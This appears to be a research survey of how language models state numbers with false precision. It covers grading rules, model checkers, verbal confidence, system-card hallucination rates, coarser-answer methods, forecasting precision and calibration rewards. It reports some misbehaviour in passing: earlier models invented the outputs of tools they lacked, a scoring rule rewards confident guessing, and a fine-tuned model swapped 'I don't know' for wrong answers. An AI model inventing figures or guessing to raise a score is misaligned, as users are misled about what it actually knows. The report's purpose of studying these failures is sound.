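ChatGPT's answer shows how much the mark depends on the grading rule. Its figures came from an older ONS page, and the ONS has since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 points each. Exact matching marks both of those figures wrong. A 10% tolerance accepts 5.0 for 4.9 but rejects 0.1 for 0.2, although the absolute error is the same, so a relative tolerance works badly near zero. The revision also shows that the first decimal of an official figure can still change more than forty years later.

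At least one figure in Google's summary was probably correct for a different period, though it looks far off. Google gave two figures for the fourth quarter, and one of them was 3.7%. Multiplying the four official quarterly changes together (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996) gives 1.037, or growth of 3.7% over the year to that quarter. Google had probably found the growth since the fourth quarter of 1972, when the question was about growth since the previous quarter. A grader that only marks answers right or wrong would not detect this mix-up.

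DeepSeek's figures were also all wrong, but its answer labelled them speculative and referred the user to the ONS. Marking answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for this honesty about having no source.

The trial used one question, few repeats and tools that are now outdated, so it can't provide an error rate. The Market Research Society suggests sending such questions to StatGPT, a tool from the International Monetary Fund and EPAM Systems that turns them into queries to official databases. That should prevent invented figures, though the tool would still have to choose the right series and period. The authors had seen demonstrations of StatGPT but had not tested it.

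### Models as checkers of numbers

Checking every figure by hand is slow, so researchers often have a second model do it. Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested how well models check numbers. They took claims that fact-checkers had labelled true or false, together with the evidence, and altered the numbers in six ways:

- writing digits as words ("twelve" for 12);
- rounding and adding "about";
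- replacing the number with a range;
- replacing it with a random number of the same length;
- hiding it behind # signs;
- making a percentage negative.

The first three alterations came in two versions, one that kept a true claim true and one that made it false. For example, "25 percent" became "between 20 and 30 percent" or "between 30 and 40 percent". The table shows how often some of the models gave the correct verdict when the prompt contained no examples.

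| Model | True, unaltered | True, rounded | True, as a range | False, rounded | False, as a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 73% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 69% | 55% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 83% | 61% | 44% | 95% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 72% | 68% | 62% | 89% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 72% | 70% | 88% | 82% |

The models were good at rejecting false numbers, but some also rejected many true claims that used a range. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning rejected 56% of these true claims. The columns cover slightly different sets of claims, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 40 points. If a developer used such a model as a grader, an honest "20 to 30%" would be more likely to lose marks than an exact 25%. GPT-5 showed almost no bias against ranges.

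Numbers written as words were harder to check. Llama 3.3 70B caught 91% of random replacements but only 69% of wrong numbers in this form. In one of the researchers' examples, a model accepts "fifty million dollars" as a company's revenue although the evidence gives $5,000,000.

Models scored lowest on claims with hidden numbers, where none got more than 26% right without examples. That result is hard to interpret because Aarnes and Setty counted "false" as the correct verdict, but a claim with a missing number doesn't contradict the evidence. The low scores for negative percentages come from only 51 claims.

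Showing the models examples of altered claims helped them catch errors but could also make them reject more true claims. With reasoning, the share of negative percentages that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught rose from 59% to 88%, while the share of unaltered true claims it accepted fell from 72% to 63%.

### Near misses in cardiology

A more recent medical study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), tested the model that checked the answers. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory, all about four European guidelines on heart disease. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim the checker had rejected. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four ways of finding passages.

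They reviewed all 606 of the checker's initial rejections by hand, and a doctor confirmed the errors. Only 284 of the rejected claims, or 47%, contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong in 235 cases. Another 50 claims were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline. Counting every rejection as an error would have about doubled the number of errors reported.

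Many of the 284 were repeats, and the researchers counted 59 distinct errors. Most of these were close to the truth. Wrong numbers, such as a shifted cutoff or dose, made up 42% of the 59, and correct statements applied to the wrong population made up 10%. In another 10%, the model cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain.

The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. In two answers, GPT-5.4 gave 175 beats per minute as the minimum rate for a type of episode in which the heart's upper chambers beat very fast, but the guideline sets the minimum at 170. A third answer gave a blood-pressure target that wrongly excluded 130.

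The grader needs an exact match for the threshold of 170, because a patient with a rate of 172 is above 170 but below 175. A 10% tolerance would accept 175, since the error is only 3%. An exact match would be far too strict for an estimate such as a survey result, so a good test needs a separate margin for each question. Masimov and colleagues don't say where the 175 came from. It could be a real figure from an older guideline, as some of the rejected claims were.

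Five errors in 100 doesn't mean that 5% of accepted claims were wrong. The researchers had deliberately included all 11 claims that a second model disputed, out of a pool of 300, and 3 of those were wrong. Only 2 of the other 89 were. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives

$$\frac{289}{300} \times \frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300} \times \frac{3}{11} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3%, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. The paper also applies this rate to all 14,274 accepted claims and estimates 452 errors, with an interval of 95 to 963. "Probably between 100 and 1,000" would suit the evidence better.

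The instructions limit what the study can show about honesty. The researchers told GPT-5.4 to be specific about thresholds and not to hedge, because vague wording can hide an error from the checker. But this also prevented the model from expressing uncertainty about whether the threshold was 170 or 175.

### How precise is "87% sure"?

A model's confidence in its answer is also a number, and it can be falsely precise. "87% sure" has an implied interval of 86.5% to 87.5%. To check it that finely, a researcher would need many answers with the same label. The number of answers needed for a 95% interval that narrow is about

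$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.87 \times 0.13}{0.005^2} \approx 17{,}000$$

About 700 would be enough to check it to the nearest 5%.

When models state their confidence as a number, they use only a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify statements as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It used eight values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. On three other datasets it never used more than twelve values. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers clustered similarly. A reader may take "95%" as a measurement when it is closer to a stock phrase like "fairly sure".

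The clustering limits the choices of anyone who accepts only answers above some level of confidence. On the first dataset, a user could reject 24% of Qwen's answers and get 97.9% accuracy on the rest, or reject 40% and get 98.7%, but no threshold would reject a share in between.

Comparisons between methods can also be misleading when a method produces only a few confidence thresholds. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measure the area under the curve. Drawing straight lines between the few points gives the method credit for thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested a method that asks the model the same question four times and uses the level of agreement as its confidence. It ranked first of five methods when they used straight lines and last when they counted only the real thresholds.

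They propose a finer measure that uses the probability of each digit the model might have written. For example, a model might write "95" when the first digit had a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second had an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The tens average 87 and the units average 4, so the method reports 91. The method gave at least 630 different values per dataset and sorted right answers from wrong ones slightly better. With it, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28% of answers.

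The extra digits didn't make the numbers more accurate as probabilities, though. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 23.5 points with the plain method and 23.4 with the finer one. A score of 91.3 may help a program rank answers, but a user shouldn't read it as a 91.3% chance of being right.

### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may not be mainly an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Then, in a separate step, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

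Kumaran measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance would give 50%. For four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 51% to 68% for stated numbers and 62% to 80% for confidence calculated from token probabilities. The stated numbers predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right, typically by about 20 points. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four reasoning models, including a preview of Gemini Flash 3.

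In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. All four models without reasoning got fewer than half of those questions right.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some level, its confidence will predict that decision very well even if it estimates correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decision but barely predicted correctness. This supports the claim that stated confidence includes something unrelated to truth, but only if token probabilities measure the model's evidence well.

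In an earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced stated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B and found that the model forms it while producing the answer, before anyone asks for it. They also found that it contains information beyond token probabilities, which they interpret as a richer judgment of the answer's quality. The later results suggest that much of this extra information is a tendency to stand by the answer. So "87% sure" reflects something inside the model, but the answer doesn't necessarily have an 87% chance of being right.

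### Error rates in system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. These give error rates for facts in general, which don't show how many of the errors were invented figures. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a benchmark with questions on 41 topics that the model answers from memory. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, whether the question asks for a number or a name.

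Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and the two models' net scores were almost the same. Because an error subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model could therefore do well on this test and still state many figures it was only 60% sure of.

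Rankings on this benchmark also depend on the denominator. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first on the overall index but 15th on a measure of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted ignorance. To see how both can be true, suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10, while another gets 40 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 50. The first has the better net score, 50 against 30. But it answered wrongly, rather than abstaining, on 67% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 17% for the second.

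OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2, an older model, also depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect but 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The two rates are compatible if a typical response contains about seven claims, since $1 - 0.992^7 \approx 0.055$. Compared with GPT-5.1, the per-claim error rate fell by 47% and the per-response rate fell by 34%.

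A user learns even less from a relative figure alone. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer invented claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on an internal set of medical, legal and financial prompts. The rate could have fallen from 2% to about 1%, or from 20% to about 10%.

The closest measure of how often models invent figures comes from tests in which a model lacks a tool or document that the task requires. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 84.8% on a test of missing capabilities, where the previous best was 61.8%, and 93.8% on a test of missing context, where the previous best was 80.8%. Earlier models often made up the output of a tool they didn't have, which could include numbers, while Mythos Preview said that it lacked the tool. But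 these tests also count other kinds of invention. A developer could measure invented figures directly by asking for quantities that nobody has recorded and counting how often the model gives a number without calling it a guess.

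## Giving coarser answers when detail is uncertain

When a model can't reliably give an exact figure, it can give a less detailed answer that it has better grounds for, such as the year of an event instead of the day. This is an alternative to both guessing and answering "I don't know".

In December 2023, Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024). The answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so each had the right year but the wrong day and month. The model apparently had reliable information only about the year, but gave a full date because that is the usual format for a birthday.

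### Several correct answers to one question

A model that correctly answers "1958" is marked wrong if the answer key contains only "1 December 1958". Yona and colleagues therefore built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers from finest to coarsest. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. A separate informativeness score gives full marks to the finest answer and less to each coarser one, so a model can't do well on both scores by always naming the country.

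They also proposed a way to produce coarser answers, called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). DRAG randomly samples several of the model's answers to the same question, then has a model write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. The three dates for Bils would become "1958". If the sampled answers have nothing useful in common, the output is "I don't know".

Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The medium-sized version normally got about half of questions wrong even when coarse answers counted, and only about 5% of its answers were correct but coarse. Aggregation raised that share to about 20% and cut errors to a little over a third of questions. Inviting the model to abstain reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model declined to answer about 20% of questions, compared with 7% under aggregation.

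Allowing coarser answers helped most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less popular on Wikipedia, the larger PaLM 2's accuracy on exact answers fell steeply, but its accuracy levelled off when coarse answers were allowed. Yona and colleagues conclude that models still know something about obscure subjects, but in less detail. Some of the correct coarse answers may be guesses, though. As they point out, a model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

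### When the year is a better answer than the day

How sure should a model be of the day before it gives one? Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, a study from November 2026, use a score that gives a definite answer. A wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0. A correct answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far it narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they treat a range of 1,000 years as no information and a single day as complete information. A correct answer that covers $w$ years earns

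$$G = \frac{\ln(1000/w)}{\ln(1000 \times 365)}$$

A correct year therefore earns $\ln 1000 / \ln 365{,}000 \approx 0.54$. Someone whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right expects

$$pG - (1-p) = p(1+G) - 1$$

Suppose a model is 95% likely to have the right year and 30% likely to have the right day. Giving the year scores an average of 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05, or about 0.46. Giving the day scores an average of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, which is worse than saying nothing.

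The break-even point comes from setting the two expected scores equal. The day is the better answer when $2p_{\text{day}} > 1.54\,p_{\text{year}}$, which means

$$\frac{p_{\text{day}}}{p_{\text{year}}} > \frac{1.54}{2} = 0.77$$

A date with the right day also has the right year, so this ratio is the probability that the day is right if the year is right. A model should therefore add the day only if this probability is at least 77%. If the year has a 95% chance of being right, the full date needs about a 73% chance.

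An answer must also be worth giving at all, which requires $p > 1/(1+G)$:

| Answer | Score if correct | Chance needed to beat "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Month | 0.73 | 58% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

A model needs more certainty to give a coarser answer because a correct one scores less and a wrong one is penalized just as much. These thresholds depend on the penalty. If errors scored 0 instead of −1, a model would need to be only 54% sure of the day, given the year.

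### Training a model to choose the level of detail

Aggregation needs many replies to every question. Ellinger and Groh tried to train models to give a suitably coarse answer in a single reply. They asked each model for the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 prominent people, repeating every question 20 times. They then used software to find the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. If the answers disagreed about the day but at least 16 put the birth in 1879, the value was 1879. The researchers rewrote the model's own answers to state that value and fine-tuned the model on them. If no value had the support of 16 answers, the training answer was "I don't know".

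This procedure does not check whether the shared value is true. It is meant to teach a model to use what it already knows, without adding new facts. The researchers also included a few questions of other kinds from GRANOLA-EQ. For these, the training answer was the finest one that the model rated as more likely than each of 20 wrong alternatives, provided that every coarser answer also passed this test.

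The table shows the average score on people left out of training. For "fixed coarsening", the researchers reduced all of the original model's answers to the same level of detail, such as the year or the country, and chose the level that gave the best score on the test itself.

| Model | Questions | Original | Fixed coarsening | Aggregation of 20 answers | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Dates | −0.74 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.03 |
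| | Places | −0.34 | −0.08 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Dates | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.30 |
| | Places | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Dates | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | Places | −0.19 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dates | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | Places | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Fine-tuning improved on the original model in seven of the eight rows. For the three smaller models, it also matched or beat fixed coarsening, but the advantage was statistically clear in only three of the six comparisons (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). Fixed coarsening is a demanding comparison here because a developer wouldn't normally know the best level in advance.

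Better scores did not always come with more correct answers. Ministral's accuracy on places fell from 44% to 32%, but its score rose because it made fewer errors. If the scoring did not penalize errors, fine-tuning would have lowered all four models' scores on places. The gains on places therefore matter only to someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

To check that the agreement rule was responsible, Ellinger and Groh also trained LFM on its own single answers, rewritten in the same style but without coarsening. That version did slightly worse than the original.

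### Models that agree with themselves and are wrong

Gemma, the largest of the four models, would have had 83% of its date answers correct if every date had simply been cut to the year, compared with 63% after fine-tuning. On places, fine-tuning lowered Gemma's score slightly, though that difference could be chance. A plain instruction to give the most specific reliable answer raised the score to 0.33, the best result for places in the study.

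The likely reason is that Gemma's answers agreed with each other more often than they were right. The agreement rule gave Gemma 1,318 exact days to learn and only 105 cases of "I don't know", while LFM got 89 exact days and 748 cases of "I don't know". The threshold of 16 in 20, or 80%, is close to the 77% break-even point, so it would suit this score well if agreement matched the chance of being right, but for Gemma it evidently didn't. On a separate set of people, the date values that at least 16 of Gemma's answers supported scored 0.26, while those that all 20 supported scored 0.36. Requiring all 20 to agree only reduced the share of questions covered from 91% to 86%. Ellinger and Groh used one threshold for all the models and did not retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

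A model's answers can all agree and still be wrong. All 20 of Gemma's answers put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, and the fine-tuned model learned to give that year, but he was born in 1893. "The 1890s" would have been correct, but nothing in the answers indicated that the model should be that coarse. Gemma also consistently placed the death of Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, in Nairobi instead of Mombasa. The method worked as intended for the film director David Lean, who died on 16 April 1991. Gemma originally gave the date as 20 April 1991, and after training it gave only April 1991.

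On kinds of question that weren't in the training data, such as who wrote a book or owns a building, accuracy rose for all four models, by 11 to 33 percentage points. But the change in Gemma's errors was much larger than the change in its accuracy:

| Gemma's answers on new kinds of question | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 36% |
| Wrong | 24% | 61% |
| "I don't know" | 51% | 3% |

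The training had largely replaced admissions of ignorance with wrong answers. Under the same −1 penalty, a model with these results would score higher by always abstaining.

All four models learned, to some extent, to give less detail when they were less confident. Ellinger and Groh compared the quarter of questions on which the original model was least confident, judging by its token probabilities, with the quarter on which it was most confident. Based on another language model's judgments, the odds that fine-tuning had made the answer coarser were 1.3 to 11 times as high in the low-confidence quarter, across all models and sets of questions. Some of the coarser answers give little information, though. A correct reply that a book is by "a French author" counts in the model's favour but doesn't help someone find the author's other books.

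### Long answers

A model may be reliable on some of the dozens of facts in a biography and very unreliable on others. Withholding the whole biography because of one doubtful date would discard the reliable facts too. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) gives the example of a February 2023 answer from Google's Bard, which stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The first such pictures were taken almost two decades earlier, but the statement would have been true if it had left out the word "first".

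The selective abstraction method splits an answer into single claims and has the model rate its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen threshold, the model writes less and less specific versions and rates its confidence in those too. The software keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text.

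To compare this with simply deleting doubtful claims, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information an answer keeps. They estimate what share of possible subjects a claim would fit. If it fits $m$ of $N$ subjects, its information is

$$I = 1 - \frac{\ln m}{\ln N}$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom about 20,000 were born in London and 135,000 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 for information, and "born in England" scores 0.28. Changing "London" to "England" keeps about 70% of the information that would be lost by deleting the claim.

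Goren and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. They plotted the share of wrong claims against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Selective abstraction reduced this area, compared with deletion, by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Merely telling the models to match their detail to their confidence worked less well, with error rates about 10 to 12 points higher on average at the same level of information.

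The method relies on the model's stated confidence. This is a weakness because Kumaran found that stated confidence mostly tracks a model's commitment to its answer. In Goren and colleagues' tests, however, stated confidence worked better than confidence calculated from token probabilities. A developer can also correct for this weakness by using questions with known answers to choose the threshold, much as conformal adjustment does for intervals. Error rates on new questions were then close to the target, with some variation.

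Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use a simpler version that keeps each claim, replaces it with one coarser version, or drops it. The faults they want the method to fix include numbers more exact than the evidence supports. A correct original claim scores 1, a correct coarser one 0.6, a dropped one 0 and an unsupported one −1. By the same reasoning as before, the original is worth keeping if its chance of being right is more than 80% (1.6/2) of the coarser version's, which is close to the 77% for days and years.

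They tested this on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 made in answer to 2,280 questions:

| Treatment of claims | Share of stated claims with support | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Accept or withhold whole answers | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Drop doubtful claims | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or drop, with preset thresholds | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Keep, coarsen or drop, with tuned thresholds | 98.7% | 0.913 |

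Most of the improvement came from dropping claims. Judging by the reported totals, the best version coarsened only about 260 claims, or 2%, which explains why it scored 0.011 higher than deletion. With the preset thresholds, the system coarsened about 2,100 claims. This made the text slightly more reliable but less useful overall, because most of those claims had been fine.

That result shows why a test of coarser answers must also measure how much detail they lose. Huang and colleagues warn that a developer could otherwise make a weak system look trustworthy by having it give vague answers.

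### Percentages and money

Ellinger and Groh tested dates, places and questions about people or organisations. Goren et al. and Huang et al. used texts with many kinds of claims and did not report separate results for numbers. So there is little direct evidence that these methods work for percentages or sums of money.

One could score percentages the same way, treating "0% to 100%" as no information and a range of a tenth of a point as complete information. A correct answer that covers $w$ points would then earn $\ln(100/w)/\ln 1000$. For the doctor with 3 recoveries in 11 patients, we again assume that every recovery rate was equally likely at the start.

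| Answer | Score if correct | Chance of being correct | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.3% | 1.00 | about 0.3% | −0.99 |
| 27% | 0.67 | about 3% | −0.95 |
| 30%, to the nearest ten | 0.33 | about 30% | −0.60 |
| 10% to 57% | 0.11 | about 95% | 0.05 |

Only the wide range is better than "I don't know", and only just. Rounding to the nearest ten doesn't go nearly far enough.

The agreement rule is harder to transfer to numbers, because rounding can separate answers that are close together. Suppose a model's 20 answers are spread evenly from 22% to 28%. About half round to 20% and half to 30%, so neither value gets the required 16 votes and the rule produces "I don't know", although the answers differ by at most six points. A range would handle this better than a rounded number. For money, the levels of precision should be based on ratios or significant figures, since a $1 million error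 matters far more in a school's budget than in a national one.

A coarse number is harder to recognize than a coarse date. "1958" plainly leaves out the day, but "30%" may look exact, so a model that rounds a percentage also has to write "about" or give the range.

The agreement rule also wouldn't catch a false statistic that is common on the web. If "27%" is such a statistic, twenty answers may agree on it, just as Gemma's answers agreed on 1898.

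### The case for keeping the digits

Some forecasters argue that rounding is the wrong way to express doubt. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends giving your best estimate unrounded and stating separately how firmly you hold it. It accepts, however, that a doctor shouldn't report 1 recovery in 7 as 14.285% without further comment.

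The post's main example is an offhand estimate that the UN has a 12% chance of declaring a famine in South Sudan this year. A forecaster may prefer to say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming overconfident. But someone who multiplies that 10% into an estimate of the value of famine prevention will get a result a sixth too low. The audience also can't tell whether "10%" is exact or rounded, or how unlikely "pretty unlikely" is. The post suggests saying "12%, but with another five hours of work I'd expect to move by 6%". This gives the audience the original estimate and the degree of uncertainty, which rounding only hints at.

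The post answers two objections. The first is that most people can't tell a 12% chance from a 10% chance, so the last digit is noise. The post replies that even an unreliable digit may tend to bring the estimate closer to the truth. Someone torn between 10% and 15% who thinks 10% somewhat more likely may say 12%, and rounding discards that judgment. The second objection is that the gain in accuracy is too small to matter. The post replies that if a decision depends on whether the chance is 12% or 10%, the estimate deserves more work, and if there is no time for that, the unrounded figure is still slightly better. It accepts that this isn't worth the trouble when telling a friend how long a trip into town will take.

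This advice suits a language model only if the model can also say how firmly it holds an estimate such as "12%", and models usually make their intervals too narrow. Readers may also copy the 12% without the qualification, whereas a copied "about 10%" still conveys some uncertainty. But a program that uses the number in a further calculation should get the unrounded value, in line with Cole's advice to round only at the end. A developer could test the qualification by letting the model search for an hour's worth of evidence and measuring how far its estimate moves.

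### What rounding costs

Under the Brier score, stating $q$ on a belief of $p$ adds $(q-p)^2$ to the expected score, so rounding a calibrated 12% to 10% costs

$$(0.12 - 0.10)^2 = 0.0004$$

An honest 12% forecast has an expected score of 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, and rounding it to 10% makes that score only about 0.4% worse. Rounding barely changes an average score over many forecasts, but it throws off a calculation that multiplies by the probability by a sixth, which is consistent with the complaint about famine prevention.

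Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when rounded much more coarsely. They used 888,328 forecasts of world events, such as elections and weapons tests, made by 1,832 people in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the forecasts into equal ranges, replaced each with the midpoint of its range, and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven ranges correspond to a scale of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain", and two ranges amount to saying only "likely" or "unlikely".

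| Forecasters | Seven ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 40% worse | 236% worse | 562% worse |

These are averages across questions, and a few large changes inflate the superforecasters' figures. Their median loss with seven ranges was 10%. Their scores were also close to zero to begin with, so a small absolute loss is large in percentage terms.

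The results support the forum post for skilled forecasters, but much less for everyone else. Rounding forecasts into seven ranges, each about 14 points wide, is coarser than rounding 12% to 10%, yet the untrained forecasters lost almost no accuracy. The post itself reports that rounding to the nearest ten points measurably hurt only the superforecasters, and that rounding to the nearest five didn't measurably hurt any group. It argues that the other losses were real but too small to detect, which is plausible, but losses that small can't matter much in ordinary use.

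A developer could repeat the exercise on a language model's forecasts to see whether its probabilities are more like those of the superforecasters or those of the untrained volunteers. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a general version of this test, which changes a set of forecasts by increasing amounts until their score becomes significantly worse.

Rounding is most dangerous near 0% and 100%. Suppose a treatment has a 0.4% risk of death, or about 40 deaths among 10,000 patients, and a model rounds this to 0%. The rounding adds only 0.004², or 0.000016, to the expected Brier score. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if a patient dies, the penalty is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. Because this has a 0.4% chance of happening, the expected penalty is infinite too. Rounding 12% to 10% would add only about 0.002 to the expected logarithmic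 score.

In Friedman and colleagues' data, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and the researchers had to change them to 1% and 99% to use a logarithmic score. Barbara Mellers, a member of the team, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real" but that scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

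That was clearly true of the superforecasters. For the other forecasters, rounding the most extreme estimates made scores worse on average but slightly better at the median. Rounding moved their lowest estimates away from 0% to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest range, which helped where they had been overconfident. An overconfident model might benefit in the same way from a rule against stating 0% or 100%.

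Small probabilities need to be rounded to significant figures rather than decimal places, because rounding to the nearest whole percent turns 0.4% into 0%. A nonzero number rounded to one significant figure never becomes zero. For 0.4%, a model could also write "about 1 in 250", which is short and easy to picture.

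## Rewarding models for calibrated numbers

Developers can widen a model's intervals or make its answers less precise after training. They can also change the training reward to favor calibrated numbers over overconfident ones.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version included the rule "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule is a guideline, the document's lowest level of authority, so context can override it. The rules against lying and factual errors rank one level higher. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also asks for calibrated confidence.

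These norms concern confidence in general. They cover false precision in principle, since "27.3%" suggests more certainty than "about a quarter", but a model that follows them still has to work out how many digits to write. For example, it could write "I'm not certain, but I think it's 27.3%", which expresses uncertainty but is too exact.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts for 225 requirements, and GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The test averages fewer than three prompts per requirement, so it can't show much about any one of them. Guo and Wolfe don't mention numerical precision.

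### A reward for stated confidence

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that favours higher-scoring answers. When a question has a known answer, the model usually scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 on average, whether it presents its answer as a guess or a certainty.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

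$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and says so, it earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, which averages 0.09. If it claims certainty, it earns 1 or −1, which averages −0.4. In general, a model with a chance $p$ of being right expects

$$p - \left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating confidence $q = p$. That reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

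The logarithmic score, also a proper scoring rule, lacks this second property. If a developer used it in place of the squared error, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The model would earn more by giving an absurd answer to every question on which it was less than about 65% sure. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for scoring rules with a limited penalty, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

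The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs of text, and they removed some of the relevant ones so that the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence.

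| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
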